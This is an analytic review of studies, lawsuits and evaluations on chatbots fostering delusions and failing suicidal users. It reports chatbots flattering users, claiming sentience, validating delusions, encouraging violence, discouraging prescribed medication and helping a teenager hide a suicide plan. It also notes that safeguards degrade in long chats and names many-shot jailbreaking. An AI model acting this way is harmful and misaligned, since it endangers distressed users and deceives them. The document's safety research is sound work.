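| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents what it can do | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |

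The check was small, at twenty messages per code, but the figure for claims of sentience looks much more reliable than the one for grand significance. It is easy to recognise when a chatbot says it has feelings, but even the human raters could hardly agree on when praise counted as grand significance.

Moore and colleagues also report that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusion. This figure is much higher than 15.5% because it includes the chatbots' messages and broader codes, such as mystical themes and false claims about the chatbot's abilities. It does not mean that users were delusional in nearly half of what they wrote.

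The preprint reports three other results inconsistently. The figures here come from the team's summary, which cites the version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference.

- Sycophancy: the summary gives more than 70% of chatbot messages. The text calls summaries of the user's own words the most common form, at 36.3%, but the full results give 65% for praise and encouragement.
- Romantic interest: the summary says that 15 of the 19 users expressed it, while one passage of the preprint says all 19 did. Both may be right, because 15 is the number who did so in at least five messages.
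- Encouragement of violence: the summary gives 33.3% of cases, while one passage gives 17%. The lower number is probably a slip, since 16.7% is the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence.

### Longer conversations after talk of love or sentience

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. It was also 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Each of the 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as though it had a mind.

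The researchers then asked whether such messages came before longer conversations. For each code they fitted this model:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · (code present) + β₂ · (fraction of the conversation completed)

After a romantic message from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. The preprint's wording of the result for claims of sentience is ambiguous, but Jared Moore told Futurism that those conversations also tended to be about twice as long.

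The result is weaker evidence of cause than it seems. Halfway through any conversation, the number of messages remaining is half the total, so the model in effect compares the lengths of whole conversations. It shows that love and sentience come up more in long ones. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep someone typing, and the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues make that plausible, but a user who is already attached will probably both write more and talk more about love. A few heavy users also received most of the romantic messages, which make up 11.5% of all messages in the logs but only 9.1% of the chatbot's messages in the average participant's log.

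### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones.

The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain after 66.2% of the suicidal messages, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They did worse with violence, encouraging it twice as often as they discouraged it. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

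The 9.9% amounts to about seven cases. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, so the figure depends heavily on how the chatbots answered a few people. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand, but not all of the chatbots' replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages that the model had flagged as facilitating self-harm, so the true number could well be below seven. The logs are good evidence that chatbots have sent such replies to real people in distress, but 9.9% is not a reliable failure rate for chatbots in general.

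One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. According to the researchers' account of the log, this user was in love with the chatbot and believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide.

### The 185 reports to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project, the Montreal support group that helped find participants for the log study, also collected reports of harm through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the 237 responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 reports from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The median age of the affected person was 35, and 68.1% of the reports concerned ChatGPT.

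Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. They found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, or 55.1%. In 50 of those, the person reporting said the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious. Grandiose beliefs outnumbered persecutory ones by 58 to 35, which Morrin and colleagues think might reflect the chatbots' flattery.

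Sixty-one reports mention the breakdown of a relationship, 39 a hospital admission and 31 the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand reports describe a death by suicide. The researchers could not verify any of these accounts, and a form filled in afterwards cannot establish whether, or how much, a chatbot contributed to those deaths.

Users and relatives described different things.

| Feature | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
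|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot validated the beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Morrin and colleagues point out that people who are losing touch with reality may not recognise it. Relatives may be more likely to report the worst cases. They also see someone withdraw without seeing what the chatbot wrote, which probably explains why the last two rows show the opposite pattern.

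The questions may explain part of the gap between relatives' reports and self-reports. The form for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive, and both features are common in the second-hand reports. It did not include a question about earlier diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness is misleading. Among people who reported on themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 8.4% a psychotic disorder.

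Most of the 86 reports that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update and extended ChatGPT's memory in April. They also note that more people were using chatbots. The update was live for less than a week, so it cannot directly explain harm that began in the summer. The reporting form may also have contributed to the cluster, because it opened in August 2025 and people who find one are likely to describe something recent.

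Before the third rater stepped in, the paired raters agreed in 70.8% of reports on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52). Many reports were too brief to show how firmly the person held the belief, and other raters might have counted noticeably more or fewer than 102. Agreement was weaker on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness (kappa 0.35). The raters always agreed on whether a report described a death by suicide.

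Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project support group, co-wrote the paper, but the King's College London team did the coding and analysis without the group. Morrin and another author receive funding from OpenAI for separate mental health research.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or developing expansive theories with the chatbot, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority. Some acted on their new beliefs by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. The interviewees had since decided that the conversations misled them, and this may affect which moments they recall as turning points.

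### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises a study in which the university's researchers looked for harm among patients who had not come forward to report it. The team included Østergaard, the psychiatrist who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings in the records of 53,974 people who had used one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025.

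Of 10.7 million clinical notes, 181 contained one of these words, covering 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating problems (five). The notes also described 32 patients who appeared to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

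The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the records and 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, but neither figure is a reliable rate of harm. The 0.07% is probably too low because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Staff were also more likely to record chatbot use that seemed to be causing trouble, so the 30% is probably too high. Even patients who mention a chatbot may not say what they told it, as Kahlon and colleagues describe in other reported cases.

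The criteria for possible harm were broad enough to include patients who had delusions about a chatbot, even though its replies may not have caused their illness.

Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and expects researchers to find many more. Mentions of chatbots in the notes increased over time, though he attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His argument is a reasonable ground for caution in a clinic, but the records don't fully support it. Aarhus University acknowledges that the study does not document a causal link.

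### Three patients and the other possible causes

In three case reports from 2026, each patient had at least one other plausible cause of illness.

The first was a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department in England after a week of racing thoughts and grandiose beliefs. Shah and Morrin (2026) report in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that his symptoms began after an event where he took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights. He had no psychiatric history, but he had gambling debts and stress at work. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

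He gave the doctors a transcript of a conversation with ChatGPT that continued until he was waiting in the emergency department. Some of the advice was sensible, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But most of ChatGPT's replies supported his beliefs. When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and that he was "checking in, wanting care". It also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had just prescribed. He refused the drug and told them a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

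Doctors detained him under mental health law. In hospital he slept, agreed to take the antipsychotic and had no access to ChatGPT, and within two weeks he was better. Because these changes happened together, it is unclear which of them helped. He was still mildly manic when he later entered a private clinic, even though his care plan had continued to rule out ChatGPT, which suggests the illness could persist without the chatbot. Looking back, the patient described a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

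The second patient, described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), was a 13-year-old girl. Her parents brought her to hospital after seven days of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had a slight fever, believed that she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents took her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

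She probably had a virus, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She also had a history of anxiety and low mood, and a family history of mood disorders. Her mania cleared up within three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. That would explain the episode without any chatbot, although the chatbot may still have shaped her beliefs. Talking to it may also have kept her awake, and lack of sleep can make mania worse. She later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to it, and that it was "like a replacement friend".

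The third patient's delusions began before his heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot was probably not their origin. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. After that, his use of a chatbot he called Noah grew to take up most of the evening. When he worried about the drug, Noah repeatedly agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

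After six weeks he had hardly improved. A peer-support worker won his trust and learned about Noah, and his doctors switched him to a monthly injection. They avoided arguing about whether Noah was right and talked with him about the harm its advice had done. He also deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory and joined an in-person support group. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas think that the chatbot's advice probably contributed to the first treatment's failure, but add that he may also have skipped doses because he did not believe he was ill.

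A chatbot's effect on treatment is easier to trace than its effect on belief. In the first and third cases, a chatbot advised a patient against a prescribed drug, and the patient did not take it as prescribed. Either man might have refused anyway, but both the advice and the refusal were specific. A chatbot can also cause psychosis in ways that have little to do with agreeing with the user. In an earlier case that Shah and Morrin cite, a patient became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion.

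### Where the sources agree

The logs, reports and case histories all include examples of chatbots affirming beliefs they should have questioned. Grandiose ideas and the belief that the AI is conscious recur in the logs and the 185 reports. Delusions are also the largest category in the Danish records, which were not limited to patients who had complained about a chatbot. In several accounts, the person slept less and saw other people less as the conversations grew longer.

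These sources are not fully independent. The Human Line Project collected all 185 reports and helped recruit the people whose logs were studied, so some users may appear in both sets. Moore also worked on the interview study, and Morrin co-wrote the analysis of the reports and the case report on the man who had taken drugs. The Danish study and the other two case reports come from separate teams, so they are a better test of whether the pattern appears elsewhere.

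The reports cannot be used to estimate how common these harms are, because the people in them chose to take part, and those still convinced that their chatbot was conscious would not have seen themselves as harmed. Half of the delusional cases in the reports mention validation by the chatbot, but the true share of delusions that chatbots validate could be higher or lower, since some people may not have mentioned it and others may have misremembered what the chatbot wrote. The reports also cannot show whether heavy use came before the illness or after its first signs.

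The logs do not rely on memory, but they lack a comparison group. If GPT-4o was equally flattering to people who used it for months without harm, then sycophancy in more than 70% of messages would be a general trait of the product and would not show what went wrong for these 19 users. To find out, researchers would need equally long logs from similar users who stayed well, and people would have to check the labels on more than 20 messages per code.

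## Why safeguards fail in long conversations and suicidal crises

In chat logs from 19 users, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help after only slightly more than half of the suicidal messages.

- Recognition: the model, or a classifier that reads the conversation alongside it, identifies the risk even if the user only hints at it.
- Reply: the chatbot acknowledges the distress, withholds information that could help the person to die, and points to a crisis line or someone they trust.
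- Memory: later replies take the disclosure into account, both in the same chat and in new ones.
- Escalation: if the danger grows, the system does more than write another reply, for example by alerting a human reviewer or a relative.

A failure at any point can undo the benefit of the safeguards that worked. For example, a chatbot may recommend a helpline to a user on Monday, then answer the same user's dangerous question on Thursday without taking the earlier exchange into account.

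### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August, described how the company meant ChatGPT to respond to users in crisis. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with empathy. ChatGPT was supposed to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States. Classifiers blocked replies that broke the safety rules, and ChatGPT suggested a break in very long sessions.

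OpenAI's post mentions human review only for users who planned to hurt somebody else. Those reviewers could ban the account or contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, so its response to a suicidal user consisted mostly of more on-screen text.

OpenAI admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so the software let through content it should have blocked. It also wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke the rules. OpenAI did not say how long a conversation had to be for this to happen or how often its safeguards failed. Microsoft had reported in 2023 that Bing Chat went wrong in sessions of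 15 or more questions.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents then searched his devices, found thousands of messages to ChatGPT and sued OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, quotes many of the messages. The next three paragraphs are based on that complaint, and no court has tested its claims.

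Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt no happiness, and that knowing he could end his life calmed him. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". From January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. In March he uploaded photographs of injuries from a suicide attempt, and ChatGPT recognised a medical emergency but continued the conversation.

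When Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." Five days before his death, he said he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him he did not owe them survival and offered to draft a suicide note. In the last conversation, it answered practical questions about his plan and wrote that it knew what he was asking.

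OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". Yet the system never stopped a conversation. It scored his final photograph, which showed preparations for his death, at 0% for self-harm.

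If these figures are right, OpenAI's software detected the risk hundreds of times without escalating, and then missed it when the danger was greatest. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but this count is less informative than it seems because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also contains the word.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but writing that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The filing also said he had written that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot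 safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats". The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

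ChatGPT could have both referred Adam to help more than 100 times and given the replies that the family quotes, a pattern OpenAI itself had described in August. The referrals suggest that ChatGPT often gave the right reply but that nothing further happened when Adam kept coming back. Disguised questions may explain some of the harmful answers, but if the complaint quotes the last conversation fairly, they do not explain that one, because ChatGPT acknowledged what he meant. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they do not show that the safeguards worked.

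The family's lawyers allege that from May 2024 OpenAI's written rules forbade ChatGPT to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed suicide, and that other rules required it to assume good intentions. They argue that ChatGPT therefore treated each new request as innocent, whatever Adam had written before.

Ending such a conversation could itself harm the user. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung et al., 2026) compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when a session gets difficult. It cites evidence that psychotherapy patients do worse after an imposed ending and that a dropped crisis call can interrupt a caller's recovery, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this for chatbots. A chatbot could stay in the conversation while refusing dangerous details and bringing in another person. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT kept talking but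 neither refused such details nor brought anyone else in.

### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's statement. His family sued in October. According to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), he had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophy unprompted and, over three months, persuaded him that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free.

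Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The family also alleges that ChatGPT knew he was a minor and did not intervene, according to the headline of LBCI's *Mathias Habib's family sues OpenAI* (2026).

This account comes from a relative and lawyers and includes very little of the chats themselves, so it is weaker evidence than the long quotations in the Raine complaint. If it is accurate, the risk would be harder for a classifier to detect, because a discussion of Aristotle and suffering may go on for weeks without any mention of suicidal thoughts, and each message could pass for homework.

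### Metaphors and role-play

Chatbots are worse at recognising indirect warnings than plain ones. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues tested this in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). A researcher held a 116-turn chat with OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave the transcript to five other models as though it were their own earlier conversation, and sent each one new messages from Lee.

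In one of these messages, Lee described his death as a transformation, without mentioning suicide. GPT-4o welcomed it as "the threshold of a new beginning". Grok 4.1 Fast praised his readiness. The researchers generated five more replies from Grok to the same message, and four were also encouraging.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro objected, but only in the simulation's terms, warning Lee that he would "go offline". Nicholls and colleagues call this harm reduction within the frame. Its weakness is that Gemini's argument for staying alive would fail if Lee decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation's rules.

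Fiction causes a similar difficulty. Many people write dark stories with chatbots, and a system that treated every dark story as an emergency would be useless to them. But a model can mistake a sincere message for role-play. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Grok's reasoning sometimes noted that the user seemed to be role-playing, but Grok never checked whether this was true. In *DelusionEval*, the Chinese model Qwen3.5 reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive.

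*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, some explicit and some relying on hints. In one, the chatbot treated a user's talk of joining it in its world as a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, gave contact details for help, and by the last turn was urging the user to call the emergency services. All eight models did badly in a conversation where the user asked about founding a cult but called it a commune or retreat.

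### Distress recognised, but no help offered

A model may recognise distress but not act on it. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) generated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns between six chatbots and simulated users. They based 30 fictional users on features of 40 published cases and ran each in two versions, one delusional and one not. Both versions became equally distressed and spoke of harming themselves or others in the last four turns.

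The delusion made some chatbots much less likely to direct users to support. In those last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, did so at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but in 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%.

The researchers then had the models rate the user's distress before replying. In the last four turns, the models rated it as moderate in at least 93.6% of turns without a delusion and at least 88.1% of turns with one. OLMo and Qwen therefore failed mainly because they did not act on the distress they detected.

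Aquilina and colleagues suspect that chatbots offer less help in delusional conversations because they have accepted the user's premises. In these conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted a premise were correlated with fewer offers of help (−0.44), while in other conversations they were correlated with slightly more (+0.26). A chatbot that has agreed many times that the user has a sacred mission would contradict itself by suggesting a doctor when the user mentions self-harm. This is a hypothesis, since the correlation does not show that acceptance suppressed the help.

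Making the model assess the user's distress before each reply reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations but not in delusional ones. Having the model check for delusions and then write itself advice on how to respond worked better, but the weaker models often detected delusions incorrectly. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion.

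### How a long history changes the next reply

Nicholls and colleagues compare the effect of a long history to "many-shot jailbreaking", an attack in which someone fills the context with examples of a forbidden kind of reply. The more examples there are, the more likely the model is to write another. Months of agreeable replies to a distressed user can have a similar effect, even though the user intends no attack.

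Larger context windows have made chatbots less likely to lose a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but more likely to keep agreeing with the user's reasoning. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so a disclosure could drop out of its context window within an evening. GPT-4o could take in about thirty times as much, which kept in context both the disclosure and every earlier reply that had agreed with the user.

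Starting a new chat removes both, unless the software carries something over. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request could look harmless in a new chat if the model had no record of earlier warning signs. It introduced short notes about such signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats.

To measure the effect of conversation history, Nicholls and colleagues sent 12 of Lee's messages to each model three times, once with none, once with the first 50 turns and once with all 116. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion, and four protective ones, such as referring Lee to help. The table gives the averages.

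| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change, but already at 1.65 for risk with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then slipped to 2.47 |
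| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

A long history therefore does not weaken every model's safeguards. The same transcript that led GPT-4o to go along further with Lee's delusions gave GPT-5.2 the evidence it needed to intervene. With no earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook the delusions for metaphors. Once it had the history, it quoted Lee's remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was certain of, and called this a "red flag for over-reliance". It also apologised for earlier replies as its own, though GPT-5 Instant had written them.

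These results come from one invented conversation, and the researchers collected only one reply for almost every combination of model, message and history. *DelusionEval* has more variety because it replays real conversations. It uses 589 excerpts, most of them about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The tested model replied to each user message, and another model, GPT-5.1, judged the reply. The next test went back to the original transcript, so one bad reply could not affect the next.

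When the researchers added 350 more messages from the same conversation before an excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this rise could be due to the model copying bad replies in the added text, but the researchers still found an effect of length after controlling for how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4.

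OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content as the history grew, which seems to conflict with the improvement in the slightly older GPT-5.2. Conversation length may explain the difference. GPT-5.2 reached its best score after 50 turns of Lee's conversation and then levelled off, whereas *DelusionEval* added hundreds of messages. Lee's decline was also steep and easy to follow, and real conversations wander more.

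### Which models did better

The next table shows how often replies in *DelusionEval* contained delusional content or helped a user towards harm.

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Facilitated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

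GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts. But the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any other reply would look better. Comparing the tested models with each other is fairer. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, produced even less delusional content than GPT-5.4 but discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time.

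Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best in the other tests too. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for the three smaller open models. Grok did worst in both tests that included it. But newer or larger models were not always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to foster a personal relationship with the user in its replies (27.0% against 13.6%). None of these tests included the models released in late 2026.

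### Why single-message tests miss the problem

Developers have often tested a chatbot by sending one dangerous message, grading the reply and starting a new conversation. Shen and colleagues, in *JAMA Psychiatry* (2026), used single messages to test how chatbots respond to psychosis. Such tests can reveal serious faults. Nicholls and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models handle delusions worse than other clinical problems even without any conversation history. But a good score on single messages is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond to a user who sends hundreds.

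Suppose a chatbot answers each dangerous message safely with probability p, and a user sends n of them. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is:

P = 1 − pⁿ

If p is 99%, a user who sends one message has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe reply. The chance of at least one unsafe reply rises to 63% for a user who sends 100 messages, and to 98% for one who sends 377, the number of flagged messages in the Raine complaint. These figures assume that replies are independent, but an unsafe reply stays in the context and makes another more likely. Failures would therefore be concentrated in fewer conversations, with more in each.

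The Edelson PC complaint cites OpenAI's own tests of how GPT-4o handles requests for self-harm instructions. The model scored 100% on single messages but 73.5% in a later test that used conversations of several turns. The later test may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

Morrin and colleagues propose testing chatbots over whole conversations. A tester would score every reply, record when the first worrying one appears, and check whether the chatbot keeps up an intervention once it has started. Short tests would still be useful, but researchers would have to compare them regularly with much longer conversations to see whether the short tests predict the failures that occur in the long ones. Medical schools similarly assess a trainee's whole interview with an actor, not just the last sentence.

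Weilnhammer and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine* (August 2026), combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan, to create 30 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated user talked to the chatbot for up to ten turns, and the researchers scored risk at every turn. According to Nicholls and colleagues, risk tended to build up gradually in this study and others, and models differed substantially.

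*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30-message script, in which a user slowly becomes psychotic and the AI becomes part of the delusion. It criticises Nicholls and colleagues for testing only five models and for leaving out delusions about AI itself. The second criticism is only partly fair, because Lee's chatbot claimed to be conscious.

OpenAI has also tested how GPT-5 answers users at risk of suicide over 40-turn conversations, according to Morrin and colleagues. The August 2025 version gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in long conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The company designed the test and decided what counted as a good reply.

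### Simulated users and automated judges

Each way of testing models in long conversations has a drawback. With a fixed script, every model gets the same messages, but the user cannot react to the replies. A simulated user can react, but then each model has a different conversation. Replaying a real transcript keeps the user's own words, but the model has to continue from another model's replies, which it might never have produced itself.

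Simulated users are also more predictable than real ones. Aquilina and colleagues note that their users' distress followed set phases, whereas real suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. Two clinically trained raters agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels on whether a simulated message was delusional (kappa 0.57). Even a 16-turn conversation is very short compared with Adam's months of chats or the thousands of messages in some of the logs.

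Most tests also use the model through its API rather than the app that people use. The app's system prompt, memory and filters could make the replies better or worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-4o produced much less delusional content when *DelusionEval* replayed the transcripts than it had in the original chats. One reason may be that the replays lacked the app's system prompt and memory.

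Researchers use models as judges because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies. Nicholls and colleagues used human raters instead, citing research in which automated judges overrated replies and missed failures that experts noticed. The judge used by Aquilina and colleagues agreed well with people on whether a reply confirmed a delusion or offered help (0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on empathy (0.31 to 0.55), where the human raters also hardly agreed with each other. A judge may also favour models related to it. The judge in that study came from the same family as one of the chatbots, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a different judge and reached the same conclusions.

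Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a good reply. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) asks its judge whether a reply is judgmental toward the user or labels the user's beliefs as delusional, which suggests that such labels count as a fault. Nicholls and colleagues gave credit for challenging the delusion. GPT-5.2 earned credit in their study for telling Lee that what he saw in the mirror was a symptom of dissociation, severe anxiety or "psychotic-like perception", but the same reply might have been marked down in the 2026 paper's evaluation. Clinicians generally try to acknowledge the person's fear without endorsing the belief, and they are careful about how directly they question it, because a patient who feels attacked may stop talking to them.

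## How common the harms are and whether chatbots cause them

Tests with scripted users measure how often a model replies badly to a person in danger, but not how many such people write to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, posted on 27 October 2025, gives the best-known estimates of that number.

### What OpenAI counted

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1.2 billion users |
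|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the engineering institution IET. The last column uses the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in 2026. It assumes that the shares have stayed the same, although OpenAI has since replaced its models and the public has changed how it uses them. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs.

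OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed descriptions of each kind of sensitive conversation, which it calls taxonomies. Its system then flagged conversations that seemed to fit them. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones. OpenAI explained little else about the system in the post and gave no error rates for it.

Because signs of psychosis are rare among users, even small error rates can badly distort an estimate of how common they are. Suppose that 300 in every million users show such signs, and the classifier catches 270 of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everybody else, or about 400 people. The company would report 670 in a million, or about 0.07%, and most of the people flagged would be false alarms. A classifier that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases could also produce a figure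 of 0.07% when the true share was 0.14%. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and warned that its estimates might change materially.

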